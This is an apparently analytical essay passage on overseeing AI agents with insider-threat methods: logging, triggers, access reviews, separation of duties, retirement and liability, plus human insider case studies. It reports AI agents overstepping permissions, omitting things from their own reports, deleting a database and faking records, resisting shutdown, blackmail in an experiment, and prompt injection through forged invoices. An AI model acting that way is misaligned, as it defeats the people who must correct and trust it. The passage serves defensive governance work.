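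The agent also needs a named owner in finance who receives its alerts, approves changes to its access and answers for what it does. The agent should have its own account too. Gautam's interview with Rasmussen includes a warning about users who let agents act with the user's full permissions. If a clerk did this, the invoice agent could do anything she could, and the log would list its payments under her name.

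After the agent starts work, the company has to monitor it. The National Insider Threat Task Force guide requires agencies to be able to record keystrokes, the full content of emails and chats, screen images and copies of files. They must also be able to set triggers, which are rules that raise an alert when activity matches a pattern. Standard audit logs, which cover events such as logins, file changes and new privileges, are not enough on their own.

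Much of this monitoring is easier with an agent, because its actions already pass through the runtime as text. The company can keep a log, which the agent cannot edit, of each tool call, its result, and everything the model had read up to that point. It might set triggers for a payment request to a new account, a mailbox search for the word "password", or several refused requests within an hour. Many programmes also compare activity with a behavioural baseline, a statistical picture of what a user or agent normally does.

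Gautam points out that these records may show that an agent is misbehaving, but security staff do not know when something in the model's context has caused it to act against the company. The company can save that context (the list M from the first section), but it has no reliable way to tell which sentence in a morning's invoices will change what the agent does. An alert will therefore often have to wait until the agent first does something suspicious.

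Recording everything an employee types is a serious intrusion, so the standards require signed agreements, on-screen warnings and limits on who may see the results. The invoice agent does not need to sign anything, but the company should still restrict access to its log, which will be full of other people's correspondence.

Separation of duties prevents one actor from completing a sensitive transaction alone. The idea is familiar in accounting, and Saltzer and Schroeder included a version of it in their 1975 tutorial, comparing it to a lock with two keys. The company already applies it by letting the agent prepare payments and having a person release them. Haber told Alger that other risky actions, such as mass downloads and changes to privileged systems, should also trigger additional checks and approvals.

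The second check is valuable only if it is independent of the first. Suppose the agent and the approver would each miss 10% of bad invoices. Both will miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but the figure stays at 10% if the approver accepts whatever the agent prepares. A second agent may add little as the approver when both agents run on the same model and read the same forged email. A person who compares the payment with the warehouse's delivery record is more likely to catch the problem.

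### Access reviews

Permissions tend to accumulate. Someone grants one for a project, the project ends, and nobody has a reason to think about it again. An access review is a periodic check of whether each account still needs the permissions it holds. A typical review goes as follows:

1. Administrators list every account and its permissions, including those in systems outside the company's main login.
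2. They match each account to an owner who still works there.
3. They add what the reviewer needs to know, such as what each permission allows, who requested it and when the account last used it.
4. The owner or a manager decides whether to keep, narrow or remove each permission.
5. Administrators make the changes, and somebody checks in the system itself that the old access no longer works.

The final step is easy to neglect. A reviewer can write "remove" in a spreadsheet, but the account keeps its access until an administrator revokes it.

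Reviews can find accounts that belonged to people who have left, and permissions that employees kept after changing jobs. They can also find what Haber calls "toxic combinations", permissions that are reasonable separately but dangerous together. Suppose the company ran a pilot of the invoice agent before it built the gateway, and then reviewed the agent's access six months after the full launch. The result might look like this:

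| Permission | Last used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts mailbox | Today | Narrow to the last 90 days, which excludes the old email containing the ledger server's password |
| Read the ledger | Today | Keep |
| Prepare payments of up to £10,000 | Today | Lower the limit to £7,000, as the largest payment so far was £6,200 |
| Add suppliers to the list | Seven months ago | Remove, because the agent could create a supplier and then prepare a payment to it |
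| Read the personnel folder | Never | Remove |
| Log in to a test copy of the ledger | Eight months ago | Remove and close the account |

Several of these decisions would tighten the agent's boundary. The engineer who wrote the original policy had to guess how large the payments would be, but the reviewer has six months of figures. Access reviews are therefore useful even to a company that relies mainly on isolation.

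The "last used" column is less reliable for an agent than for a clerk. A clerk who uses a permission every week probably needs it for her job, but an agent may use one because it is trying to work around a fault. One of Jha and colleagues' agents used administrator commands this way, and a reviewer who saw only the date might have concluded that it needed them. The reviewer should ask which task required the permission, and the action log can help her answer.

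Reviewers may also approve everything without looking. A manager with 12 staff who each hold 30 permissions has 360 decisions to make, which would take two hours at 20 seconds each. If she removes a permission a colleague needs, she will hear about it the next morning, but probably nothing will happen for a long time if she leaves an unnecessary one in place. Approving the whole list is easiest, and the record will still show that she completed the review.

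Gautam sees a similar problem when agents keep asking their users for permission. He compares it to "MFA fatigue", in which people receive so many login prompts on their phones that they approve them automatically. Users say yes "without reading what they're saying yes to", and eventually tell the agent to stop asking. This is one security chief's observation about prompts during work, and it doesn't show how often managers approve access reviews without checking them. In both cases, though, one cause is that people make many small decisions and rarely see the result of a bad one.

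A company can test its reviewers by adding some permissions to the list that clearly should be removed. If a reviewer removes only four out of ten, her other approvals are weak evidence that those permissions are appropriate. The company can also shorten the list by showing her only new, unused or risky permissions.

Haber recommends giving people and agents access for a specific task and a limited time. Under that rule, the invoice agent's access to the personnel folder would have lapsed at the end of the pilot unless someone had renewed it. But useful permissions can lapse too, perhaps on the last day of the month, when the finance team is busiest. Managers may also start renewing everything by habit.

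The frequency of reviews also matters. If unneeded permissions arise at random times through the year, an annual review leaves each one in place for six months on average, and a monthly review for about two weeks. According to SecureWorld, Booth prefers continuous monitoring of accounts to reviews at fixed points. This may suit agents well, because a developer can connect one to a new tool in an afternoon. But when software detects a new permission, a person still has to decide whether the agent should have it.

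### Reports, response and departure

Colleagues often notice things that software misses. The U.S. government standards require agencies to train employees with security clearances within 30 days of when they start work or gain access to classified information, and every year after that. Agencies must also give them a secure electronic way to report concerns. The invoice agent's colleagues are the finance team, who may notice it matching invoices oddly before any trigger fires. The company should tell them what to look for and where to report it, and make it easy for suppliers to complain.

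A company should not rely on an agent to report its own conduct, given how much the agents in Jha and colleagues' tests left out. An agent might also find evidence of someone else's wrongdoing. *Executive Order 13587* bars insider-threat programmes from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing by employees and contractors, whereas Pistillo and colleagues list covert whistleblowing by a model among the misaligned actions that could amount to a leak. A company could reduce this conflict by giving the agent an approved way to report wrongdoing, such as a message to the internal auditor, and a clear instruction to use it.

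Individual reports and alerts are often too weak to justify action, so the standards require each agency to bring together information from security, counterintelligence, network monitoring, human resources and law enforcement. CISA gives similar advice to private companies. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) describes a programme that combines physical security, cybersecurity, staff awareness and community partnerships.

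In the earlier example of the doubtful £2,300 invoice, warehouse staff mention that some goods never arrived. A finance clerk notices that the number of unmatched invoices has fallen by half, which looks like good news. The technical team knows the developer updated the model two weeks earlier. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but someone who saw all three would have good reason to check every match since the update.

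Combining information can also clear a suspect. The National Insider Threat Task Force notes that basic personnel records may explain behavior that looks abnormal. A clerk who suddenly opens hundreds of unfamiliar files may have just changed jobs. The agent might double its searches because the company has bought a competitor and inherited its suppliers. The agent's owner should keep a record of such changes for the team to check.

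The response should fit the evidence. Federal programmes begin with a preliminary review and refer a matter to investigators if the threat appears real. Aviv Nahum, head of the security company Above Security, says in Alger's article that the right step may be an investigation, coaching or a restriction on access. For agents, Pistillo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and preparing procedures to contain it, revoke its authority and review what happened.

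The company might first ask a person to confirm every match. If the problem continued, it could let the agent suggest payments but no longer prepare them. After a serious incident, it would suspend the agent, save its log and notes, and repeat the original tests before restoring any of its access. Suspending a clerk on thin evidence would be unfair to her and might bring a legal claim. Pausing an agent does little harm if somebody can still process the invoices, so the company can act on weaker evidence.

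It will also need to act faster. *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (Arries, 2026) reports research cited by CISA that put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. At 2,000 invoices a month, the agent would process about 5,400 in that time. For the riskiest actions, an alert should therefore hold the payment automatically until someone has looked at it, as the isolation engineer's gateway already does with new bank accounts.

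The last stage of an insider-risk programme is handling the insider's departure. When an employee leaves involuntarily, CISA's revised guide recommends that managers coordinate with IT and security staff, remove the employee's physical and remote access, and recover company equipment. An agent's departure is easier to miss. The company may switch to another product and leave the old agent's accounts open, or the agent's owner may resign without handing the agent over to anyone.

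To retire the invoice agent, the company would cancel its access token for the banking software, close its mailbox and ledger accounts, and turn off any timed triggers that could start it again. The company would also search settings files and old logs for copies of the agent's keys. The replacement should get new credentials, and someone should read the old agent's notes before passing them on, so that a false note about a supplier doesn't carry over.

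## The case that agents fit neither model

A company could retire an agent and have its replacement working the next morning, with the old agent's notes already loaded. No employer replaces a clerk that way, and few ordinary programs keep notes that could mislead their successors. Some writers conclude that agents need their own governance model.

An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, states this view most directly. People are unpredictable, but they can do only limited damage in an hour, and they often object to bad instructions. Ordinary software works much faster but does what its programmers wrote. Agents are "unpredictable like humans, capable like software", and may carry out a careless instruction across every system they can reach before anyone notices. The writer works for Redpanda, which is building products for controlling agents.

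Unpredictability is an objection to the usual way of managing business software, in which a company tests a program and then expects it to keep working as it did in the test. The objection doesn't apply to strict isolation, which requires no assumptions about how a model will behave. Speed is a bigger problem for the insider tradition, because managers and auditors need time to notice that something is wrong.

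The essay's remedies mostly come from the two existing traditions. An isolation engineer would already want to enforce the rules in software that the agent can't alter, and an insider-threat analyst would already want a traceable identity and a responsible human. The essay makes a useful addition: while an agent is working for a user, it should be able to do only what both it and the user are allowed to do. A warehouse worker who can't prepare payments himself therefore couldn't have the invoice agent prepare one for him.

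The writer would also hide the rules from the agent so that it can't plan a way round them, which is probably a mistake for many rules. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that protection should not depend on a secret design. An invoice agent that knows about the £10,000 limit can refer a larger payment straight to a person, whereas one that doesn't will run into a refusal. Refused permissions were among the faults that led Jha and colleagues' agents to misbehave.

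### How agents differ from employees

The clerk has a salary and a reputation to protect, and she may also have debts or a grudge. The invoice agent has none of these, so it lacks the usual reasons for both fraud and honesty. It won't invent a supplier to pay off a loan. But Spinellis points out in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that an agent is often less likely than a conscientious employee to object, to report an ethical concern or to notice that a formally correct instruction is absurd.

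A company can also run a hundred copies of one agent. The copies may share a fault, so one is a poor check on another. If they also share an account, the company can't tell from the log which copy prepared a payment, and it can't shut out a faulty copy without shutting out all hundred. The O'Reilly essay therefore recommends separate credentials for each running copy. Sharing a model also makes faults easier to find and fix. A company that catches one clerk inventing suppliers learns little about its other clerks, but if it finds a fault in one copy of an agent, it knows what to look for in the others and may be able to fix them all with a single correction.

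A clerk who was careful on Friday will probably be careful on Monday, but an agent may behave differently if the developer has replaced its model. Spinellis warns that such changes can happen without notice. The company would then have an untested agent with a tested agent's permissions. The company can keep to one version if the developer allows it, and record which version took each action. It may also be able to return to last month's version if the new one is worse.

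Speed determines how much harm can happen between checks. A clerk who spends five minutes on each invoice would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to clear a backlog of 24,000. At ten seconds each, the agent would finish in under three days. A weekly review would find the clerk's systematic mistake after about 2% of the backlog, but by then the agent would have processed all of it. The company can slow the agent down, for instance by capping it at 500 invoices a day until somebody has checked the first batch, but making it more predictable is much harder.

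Investigating an agent is easier in some ways than investigating a clerk. The company can keep a complete record without having to weigh the agent's privacy. It can also repeat the event, because the agent, unlike a clerk, won't remember the first attempt. After a suspicious match, the company could run the same model on the same context 50 times, then remove one email and run it 50 more times. If the bad match appears 40 times with the email and twice without it, the email is very probably part of the cause.

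Experiments like this are valuable because the agent's own explanation is unreliable. *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a programming agent from Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing, then generated thousands of fake records and misleading system messages. The O'Reilly essay says that people, unlike agents, become more truthful as the consequences of lying grow. That overstates people's honesty, since a heavier penalty is also a reason to lie, but an investigator can at least offer an employee something in return for the truth.

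Suspension takes only seconds if the agent has its own credentials, though someone still has to trace the payments it has already prepared.

### Deterrence, loyalty and vetting

Deterrence works on employees who have never done anything wrong, because they know what happens to people who are caught and don't want it to happen to them. The best argument that agents could respond similarly is that an agent with a goal has something to lose. The O'Reilly essay cites a 2025 study by Palisade Research, in which 8 of 13 leading models resisted shutdown when it would have stopped them finishing a task. The writer suggests that organisations might design controls that use such motives.

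The same evidence is a strong argument against trying to deter agents with threats. A threat deters only if behaving well is the easiest way to avoid it, and a model that resists shutdown is avoiding it another way. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the models behaved much better when the researchers removed the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. A developer can penalise bad conduct during training, which may make a later version less prone to it. But this changes the model's habits, whereas deterrence relies on a calculation about consequences. The company using the agent also usually has no control over the training.

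Agents have a partial counterpart to human loyalty. Spinellis notes that employees form relationships and become committed to an organisation's success, which agents normally do not. But developers train models to be honest and refuse harmful requests, and this training carries over to every company that uses them. Professional ethics may be a better comparison than loyalty, since an accountant's refusal to falsify the books doesn't depend on liking her employer. Unlike an accountant's ethics, however, an agent's training can in effect be overridden by prompt injection, such as instructions a stranger has hidden in an invoice.

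Vetting carries over best, because the results of staged tests apply to every copy with the same instructions and tools. But Telang and colleagues point out that an agent that passes today may behave differently tomorrow if its model, instructions or data change. A new model also has no history like the one a background check covers, which includes years when the applicant had real opportunities to steal. It is therefore best to treat a test result as short-term approval for one version of an agent to do one job.

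### What happens when managers call an agent an employee

Thinking of agents as staff can also affect the people who supervise them. In May 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published an article on this by researchers from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the main result as managers finding 18% fewer errors when the researchers described AI as an employee. In the underlying study, the effect appeared only among managers at certain firms.

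*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and found that 23% worked for organisations that list AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. One of the paper's examples is a fictional agent called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to orders and gets monthly performance reviews.

In the experiment that followed, 813 of these managers provided usable results. Each had 20 minutes to check up to five budgets or job descriptions with planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to three groups and told them that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex, depending on the group. The documents were the same in all three groups.

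The researchers scored each manager with F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged items that really were errors and R is the share of errors that the manager flagged. Across the whole sample, describing the AI as an employee made no statistically significant difference to this or any other main outcome. The differences appeared among managers whose firms already had agents on their charts:

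| Outcome at those firms | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | About 0.37 |
| Asked for a second review when asking could cost them money | 50% | About 72% |
| Share of responsibility managers gave themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | About 27% |

F1 fell by about 16%. BCG's figure of 18% probably refers to R alone, which fell by 7 percentage points from about 39%.

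In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says these managers were "kicking it down the road". The data also allow the kinder reading that, although they checked less well, many who asked for a second review needed one. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a second review if they had found fewer than half the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had found most. At firms with agents on their charts, the "AI employee" label made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to make the right choice.

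If the survey's 23% also holds for the experiment, only about 60 managers at such firms saw each description. The shift in responsibility is also statistically weaker than the other two effects. The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and it would be reasonable to check a new tool more carefully than a colleague with a track record. But Alex had also been there for six months, and managers at these firms checked his work at least as well as the tool's.

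That comparison is some of the best evidence for the third view. Calling an agent an employee did not lead managers to supervise it as they would a person. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers put it in a separate category, holding it partly responsible even though nobody can discipline it. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

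*Harvard Business Review* has also published the opposite advice. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles and regular evaluation, partly because this makes people more willing to adopt them. Wiles and colleagues found no effect of the label on managers' wish to adopt AI, although Fuller recommends much more than a label.

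Telang and colleagues illustrate the case with a customer-service worker who may refund up to $500. An agent using a shared account with broad access might refund $5,000 in one step, because nobody gave it the worker's limit. They also propose an "autonomy ladder" that resembles a probationary period. An agent first drafts text for people to review, then answers questions from approved sources, then proposes actions for a person to confirm, and finally acts alone within narrow limits. They draw on their research and experience with deployments, but did not test the ladder against an alternative.

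The two sides disagree less than one would expect from their titles. A company can give an agent a role, a spending limit and a probationary period without giving it a name or a place on the org chart. Telang and colleagues want clear internal ownership of each agent, and Wiles told HRD that every agent should belong to a person who answers for its mistakes.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

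People in a group sometimes ignore a danger that any of them would have dealt with alone, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in agents. They asked either a single agent or a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

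The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the first goal meant treating at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the average would be at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents had to decide how much of each goal to give up.

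Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, on a news recommender task that required balancing less misinformation against more page views. A company therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

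The researchers then tried several remedies from human organisations. The table gives average results for the sepsis task across all five models. The last column shows how much of each gain remains after allowing for whether any agent tested the complete system, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
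| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 12 points |

Most of the difference between single agents and teams is associated with those three behaviours, which is consistent with diffusion of responsibility. The evidence isn't conclusive, partly because the behaviours were identified from the transcripts by another Claude model that had access to each run's outcome, though its instructions required quotations as evidence. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model.

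Peer review did not reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The safety lead, a single agent responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file, worked well on three of the five models in the sepsis task, and adding the written specification made it more reliable. In a separate test with consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above the single-agent score.

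An employee in charge of safety may work harder because she will be blamed for an accident. The lead agent had no such worry, so the appointment probably worked by changing how the agent understood its task and what it was allowed to do about a problem. The researchers observed that agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned parts even when they saw harm elsewhere. This suggests that organisational remedies that work through instructions and authority can carry over to agents, but that remedies that depend on blame are doubtful. Peer review also works through instructions, however, and it failed, so a company should test each remedy before relying on it.

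The successful remedy also conflicts with least privilege, because a lead that can change every file is a far more valuable target for prompt injection than a programmer agent confined to its own part. If the company divided its invoice work among several agents, it might let the lead stop any payment but not edit one. It is unknown whether that would be enough, because the lead in the experiment could also make repairs.

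### Who answers for what an agent does

An agent can't pay compensation or serve a sentence, so some person or organisation has to answer for what it does. The candidates are the developer that made the model, the deployer that put the agent to work, and the owner, meaning the employee in charge of the agent.

The deployer should be the first party held responsible when an agent harms outsiders. It decided to use the agent, chose its permissions and could have stopped it, and an outsider who loses money, such as a supplier, can't be expected to find out which part of the system failed. Regulators and courts have taken much the same position. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, makes a business responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm provided the agent. Telang and colleagues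 cite a 2024 case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was effectively a separate entity.

The deployer can't inspect the model and may not know that it has changed. That is a good reason to let the deployer recover its losses from the developer, but it doesn't justify leaving the supplier unpaid. California Civil Code section 1714.46 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation or whether the harm was foreseeable, so the statute leaves room to divide the loss according to who could have prevented it.

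The owner answers to her employer for supervision, which is fair only if she has time to read the alerts and the power to suspend the agent. If the invoice agent's mismatched payments cost a supplier £20,000, the company owes the supplier that money whoever was at fault. If the developer changed the model without the notice its contract required, the company should try to recover the loss from the developer. If the owner ignored three weeks of alerts, she should answer to her manager. If she asked for a delivery-note check and her manager refused it to save time, the manager should answer for that decision.

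## What human insider cases show about boundaries and monitoring

Researchers have collected thousands of cases in which employees or contractors defrauded, sabotaged or spied on the organisations they worked for. Managers sometimes ignored alerts about these people. The cases show how well access limits and monitoring worked against people who needed real access to do their jobs, but every collection leaves out insiders who were never caught.

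### The main collections

The US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, worked on three studies of insider cases with CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Randazzo, Cappelli and colleagues (2004), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 23 incidents at banks, credit unions and other financial firms between 1996 and 2002. They found the cases in press reports, court databases and Secret Service files, then used investigative records and interviews to answer several hundred questions about each. The 2005 *Insider Threat Study* of sabotage, by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center, applied the same method to 49 incidents from the same years. Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined financial fraud since 2005, with 67 cases by insiders and 13 by outsiders. Nearly all the insider cases had ended in a conviction.

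The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has a much larger and newer collection of cases. Every two years it surveys its members about frauds they have investigated in which people abused their own jobs. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Collection | Cases | Access | Earlier warning signs | How the cases came to light |
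|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randazzo and colleagues, banking | 23 incidents | In 78%, the insider was an authorised user with an active account | 27% of insiders | At least 61% through manual procedures, such as complaints and account checks |
| U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center, sabotage | 49 incidents | 43% of insiders still had authorised access | 80% of insiders | Mostly when a system failed or its data looked wrong |
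| Cummings and colleagues, financial fraud | 80 cases | 71% relied on authorised use or a non-technical way round a process | – | Where known, 41% through audits and 6% through software |
| ACFE, fraud at work | 2,402 cases | – | 84% of fraudsters | 43% through tips, 15% internal audit, 4% accident, 3% automated monitoring |

The warning signs differ between rows. In the sabotage cases they included lateness, arguments and poor work, while ACFE counts a list of behavioural "red flags". The banking figure is also too low because it includes insiders about whom there was no information as having shown no signs. Of the 18 insiders about whom there was information, seven (39%) had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand.

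### Whether insiders stayed within their access

In 87% of the incidents that Randazzo and colleagues studied, the bank insiders used simple, legitimate commands. Two credit-union employees, for instance, took money for several months to delete bad entries from customers' credit reports and invent good ones. They had permission to update the reports, so the access settings allowed every change. The losses came to more than $215,000.

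Cummings and colleagues found much the same in their later cases. In 52 of the 80, the culprit used access that an employer had granted at some point, and in another five the culprit bypassed a process by non-technical means. More than one altered bank statements and delivered them to customers by hand. Some employers had already withdrawn the access before it was misused, so fewer than the table's 71% misused current permissions.

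Many of these frauds consisted of small thefts repeated over a long time. Those that lasted 32 months or more averaged 58 thefts each, excluding one case with 756. Cummings and colleagues warn that a rule requiring a manager's approval above $10,000, for example, may never apply to an insider who steals in smaller amounts. The invoice agent's £10,000 limit has the same weakness. Adding a monthly cap for each supplier would limit the total damage from many small bad payments. This would still be isolation, because the gateway could enforce the cap without judging anyone's motives.

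In the sabotage cases, by contrast, most saboteurs (59%) had already left the organisation, and only 43% of all saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. In 26% of cases the employer had failed to switch off a departed insider's access. In the remaining 31% the employer had switched it off, but the insider got in anyway, often through someone else's account or one the insider had created earlier. Removing access promptly would therefore have closed the route used in about a quarter of the attacks, though some of those insiders might have found another.

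Of the four kinds of harm, the bank frauds were mostly misuse within access, while the sabotage was more often a boundary breach. An organisation that studied only one of these collections could easily misjudge which control it needed.

ACFE asked its members for the main weakness that had allowed each fraud. They attributed a third of the cases to a lack of internal controls, 19% to someone overriding an existing control, and 18% to a lack of management review. "Internal controls" covers both limits and checks, so the first figure doesn't favour either tradition. The second supports isolation, because a control that the culprit can override is a weak boundary. Some of those controls may also have obstructed legitimate work so often that people got used to overriding them.

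A related weakness of separation of duties is that two people can conspire. ACFE's members found more than one culprit in 49% of their cases. The median loss rose from $55,000 with one culprit to $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. Cummings and colleagues found collusion in only 16% of their cases, almost always with outsiders. Such a large difference between two sets of fraud cases is a good reason not to generalize either percentage to all insiders.

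Some people have spied without having access to classified information themselves. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences in that period. Herbig compiled the cases from open sources for PERSEREC, a research centre in the US Department of Defense. Sixty-two of the 209 had no current security clearance when they began. Of these, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, 16 passed on unclassified information, and 10 relied on what they remembered from an earlier job.

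Ending an insider's access doesn't erase what they remember. Robert Hoffman, a retired US Navy submarine specialist, wrote out secrets from memory for people he thought were Russian agents but who worked for the FBI. A company can handle this problem more easily with an AI agent, because it can delete the agent's notes when it withdraws access, provided it knows where all the copies are.

### How cases came to light

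Insider fraud usually goes undetected for a long time. In the 47 insider cases for which Cummings and colleagues had dates, an average of almost 32 months passed between the first known theft and its detection. ACFE gives a median of 12 months. The figures don't show that detection has become faster, because a few very long frauds can raise an average a lot without affecting a median, and the two samples differ in other ways.

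Tips from other people were the most common way frauds were discovered in ACFE's cases, uncovering 43% of them, compared with 15% for internal audit. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so tips from employees alone uncovered roughly 24% of the frauds. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report found frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, although organisations that set up hotlines probably take fraud more seriously in other ways too.

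The same pattern appears in the older bank cases. Customers detected at least 35% of the incidents that Randazzo and colleagues studied. Among the frauds for which Cummings and colleagues knew the method of detection, audits exposed 41%, and other non-technical means, such as customer complaints and suspicious co-workers, exposed 39%.

Software contributed much less. Automated monitoring was the first to detect the fraud in only 3% of ACFE's cases, even though roughly half of the organisations surveyed for ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* use anomaly detection or automated rules. The surveyed organisations are a different group from those in the cases. Also, if software blocks a fraud at the first attempt, nobody may investigate it as a case, so the 3% doesn't measure what share of attempted frauds the software would catch.

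When automated monitoring did find a fraud, it took a median of seven months, compared with 12 for tips. That is encouraging for the insider tradition, although seven months is still a long time, and software may be best at spotting the kinds of fraud that would have come to light early anyway.

Logs have been more useful for identifying who was responsible. In 17 of the 18 banking incidents with information on this point, system logs helped to identify the insider after someone had noticed the harm, and they did so in 70% of the sabotage cases. The invoice agent's log would therefore be worth keeping even if the company had little trust in its alerts.

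Monitoring did catch Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer in Herbig's collection who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He did not pass a routine polygraph test in October 1995, which led to surveillance and an investigation of his travel and finances, and the authorities arrested him in November 1996. By then he had identified to Russia all the trainees he had ever worked with. Of the 67 people in the collection who began spying after 1990, the authorities stopped a quarter before they could pass on anything. This is one of the few figures on failed attempts in any of these collections.

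### Six cases and four questions

Percentages can't show whether a better boundary would have been practical, because that depends on the job. Pistillo and colleagues use Robert Hanssen, Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Terry Childs as examples of insiders with authorised access. The table also includes Jack Teixeira, who leaked intelligence from an Air National Guard base, and Jérôme Kerviel, a trader whose hidden bets cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion. For each case, it records whether the act lay within granted access, whether a tighter boundary would have blocked it while still letting the person do their job, whether anyone had raised or recorded a warning, and whether anyone acted on it.

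The answers draw mainly on official findings. The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the Hanssen case in 2003, and the Air Force's inspector general reported on Teixeira in 2023. A court martial heard the evidence on Manning, and a California appeal court set out the facts about Childs in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee reviewed Snowden's conduct in 2016, and he has disputed its account. Société Générale's own inspectors investigated Kerviel. The judgments about what a tighter boundary would have done are made in hindsight.

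| Case | Within granted access? | Would a tighter boundary have blocked it? | Was there a warning? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen, FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001 | Mostly | Only in part, as his counterintelligence work needed many of the files | Yes. A relative in the FBI voiced suspicion in 1990 | No |
| Manning, US Army analyst, leaked files in 2010 | Reading them was, but copying them out was not | Probably, with no disc-writing and a cap on bulk downloads | Yes, but about her mental state rather than leaking | Too late |
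| Snowden, US National Security Agency contractor, leaked files in 2013 | In part. The committee found that he also misused colleagues' credentials | Probably, if copying to portable media had needed a second person | Only a weak one, a reprimand after a dispute at work | His access stayed the same |
| Teixeira, Air National Guard technician, leaked files in 2022–23 | He had access to the network, but no need to read the reports | Probably, if technicians could not open the reports | Yes, several | Supervisors told him to stop but did not alert security officials |
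| Childs, San Francisco network engineer, withheld passwords in 2008 | Yes | Yes, if a second administrator had held full access | Yes. Managers knew how much he alone controlled | Too late |
| Kerviel, trader, hid his positions until 2008 | He could enter trades, but not of that size | Probably, with a hard cap on the total size of positions | Yes, dozens of alerts | Staff asked questions and accepted his answers |

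All six people started with legitimate access and did much of the damage with it. This is weaker evidence for monitoring than it seems, because some of that access was broader than the job required. Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He needed a high clearance because he might come across secret material while he worked, but he did not need to read intelligence reports. His employer gave him access to a whole network when he needed access only to the equipment, and he read the reports and posted their contents on Discord, a chat service.

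Kerviel's case shows how a bank can limit the wrong quantity. His job was to profit from small price differences by making pairs of offsetting trades, so the bank paid most attention to the net amount at risk. He made one-sided bets, eventually of about €50 billion, and entered fictitious trades that appeared to balance them. Those fictitious trades would not have affected a cap on the total size of his real positions. Such a cap might have blocked some legitimate business on busy days, but even a very high one would have caught €50 billion in bets, which was more than the bank was worth.

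Tighter boundaries would have had drawbacks in other cases too. After Manning's leaks, the US military restricted the use of removable media on its secret network, making it harder for some units to move data they needed. San Francisco would have had to pay a second network administrator, or at least use some of another engineer's time. These are ordinary drawbacks, and small compared with the damage.

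Hanssen's case is the hardest to address through isolation. The FBI could have kept him out of some files, and the inspector general criticised how widely the bureau shared sensitive information. But he was an experienced counterintelligence officer, and restricting his access enough to make him harmless would have left him unable to do his job. An agent that investigates fraud across a whole company would pose the same difficulty.

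Behavioural monitoring uncovered none of the six insiders. The FBI identified Hanssen after it bought a file from a Russian source. An acquaintance reported Manning. Snowden gave his documents to journalists and then named himself, and Teixeira's leaks spread online until reporters and investigators traced them. Childs openly refused to hand over the passwords. Société Générale found Kerviel's positions through an ordinary financial check, when staff questioned an unusually large exposure to one trading partner. By then he had been hiding unauthorised trades for well over a year.

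### Signals that nobody acted on

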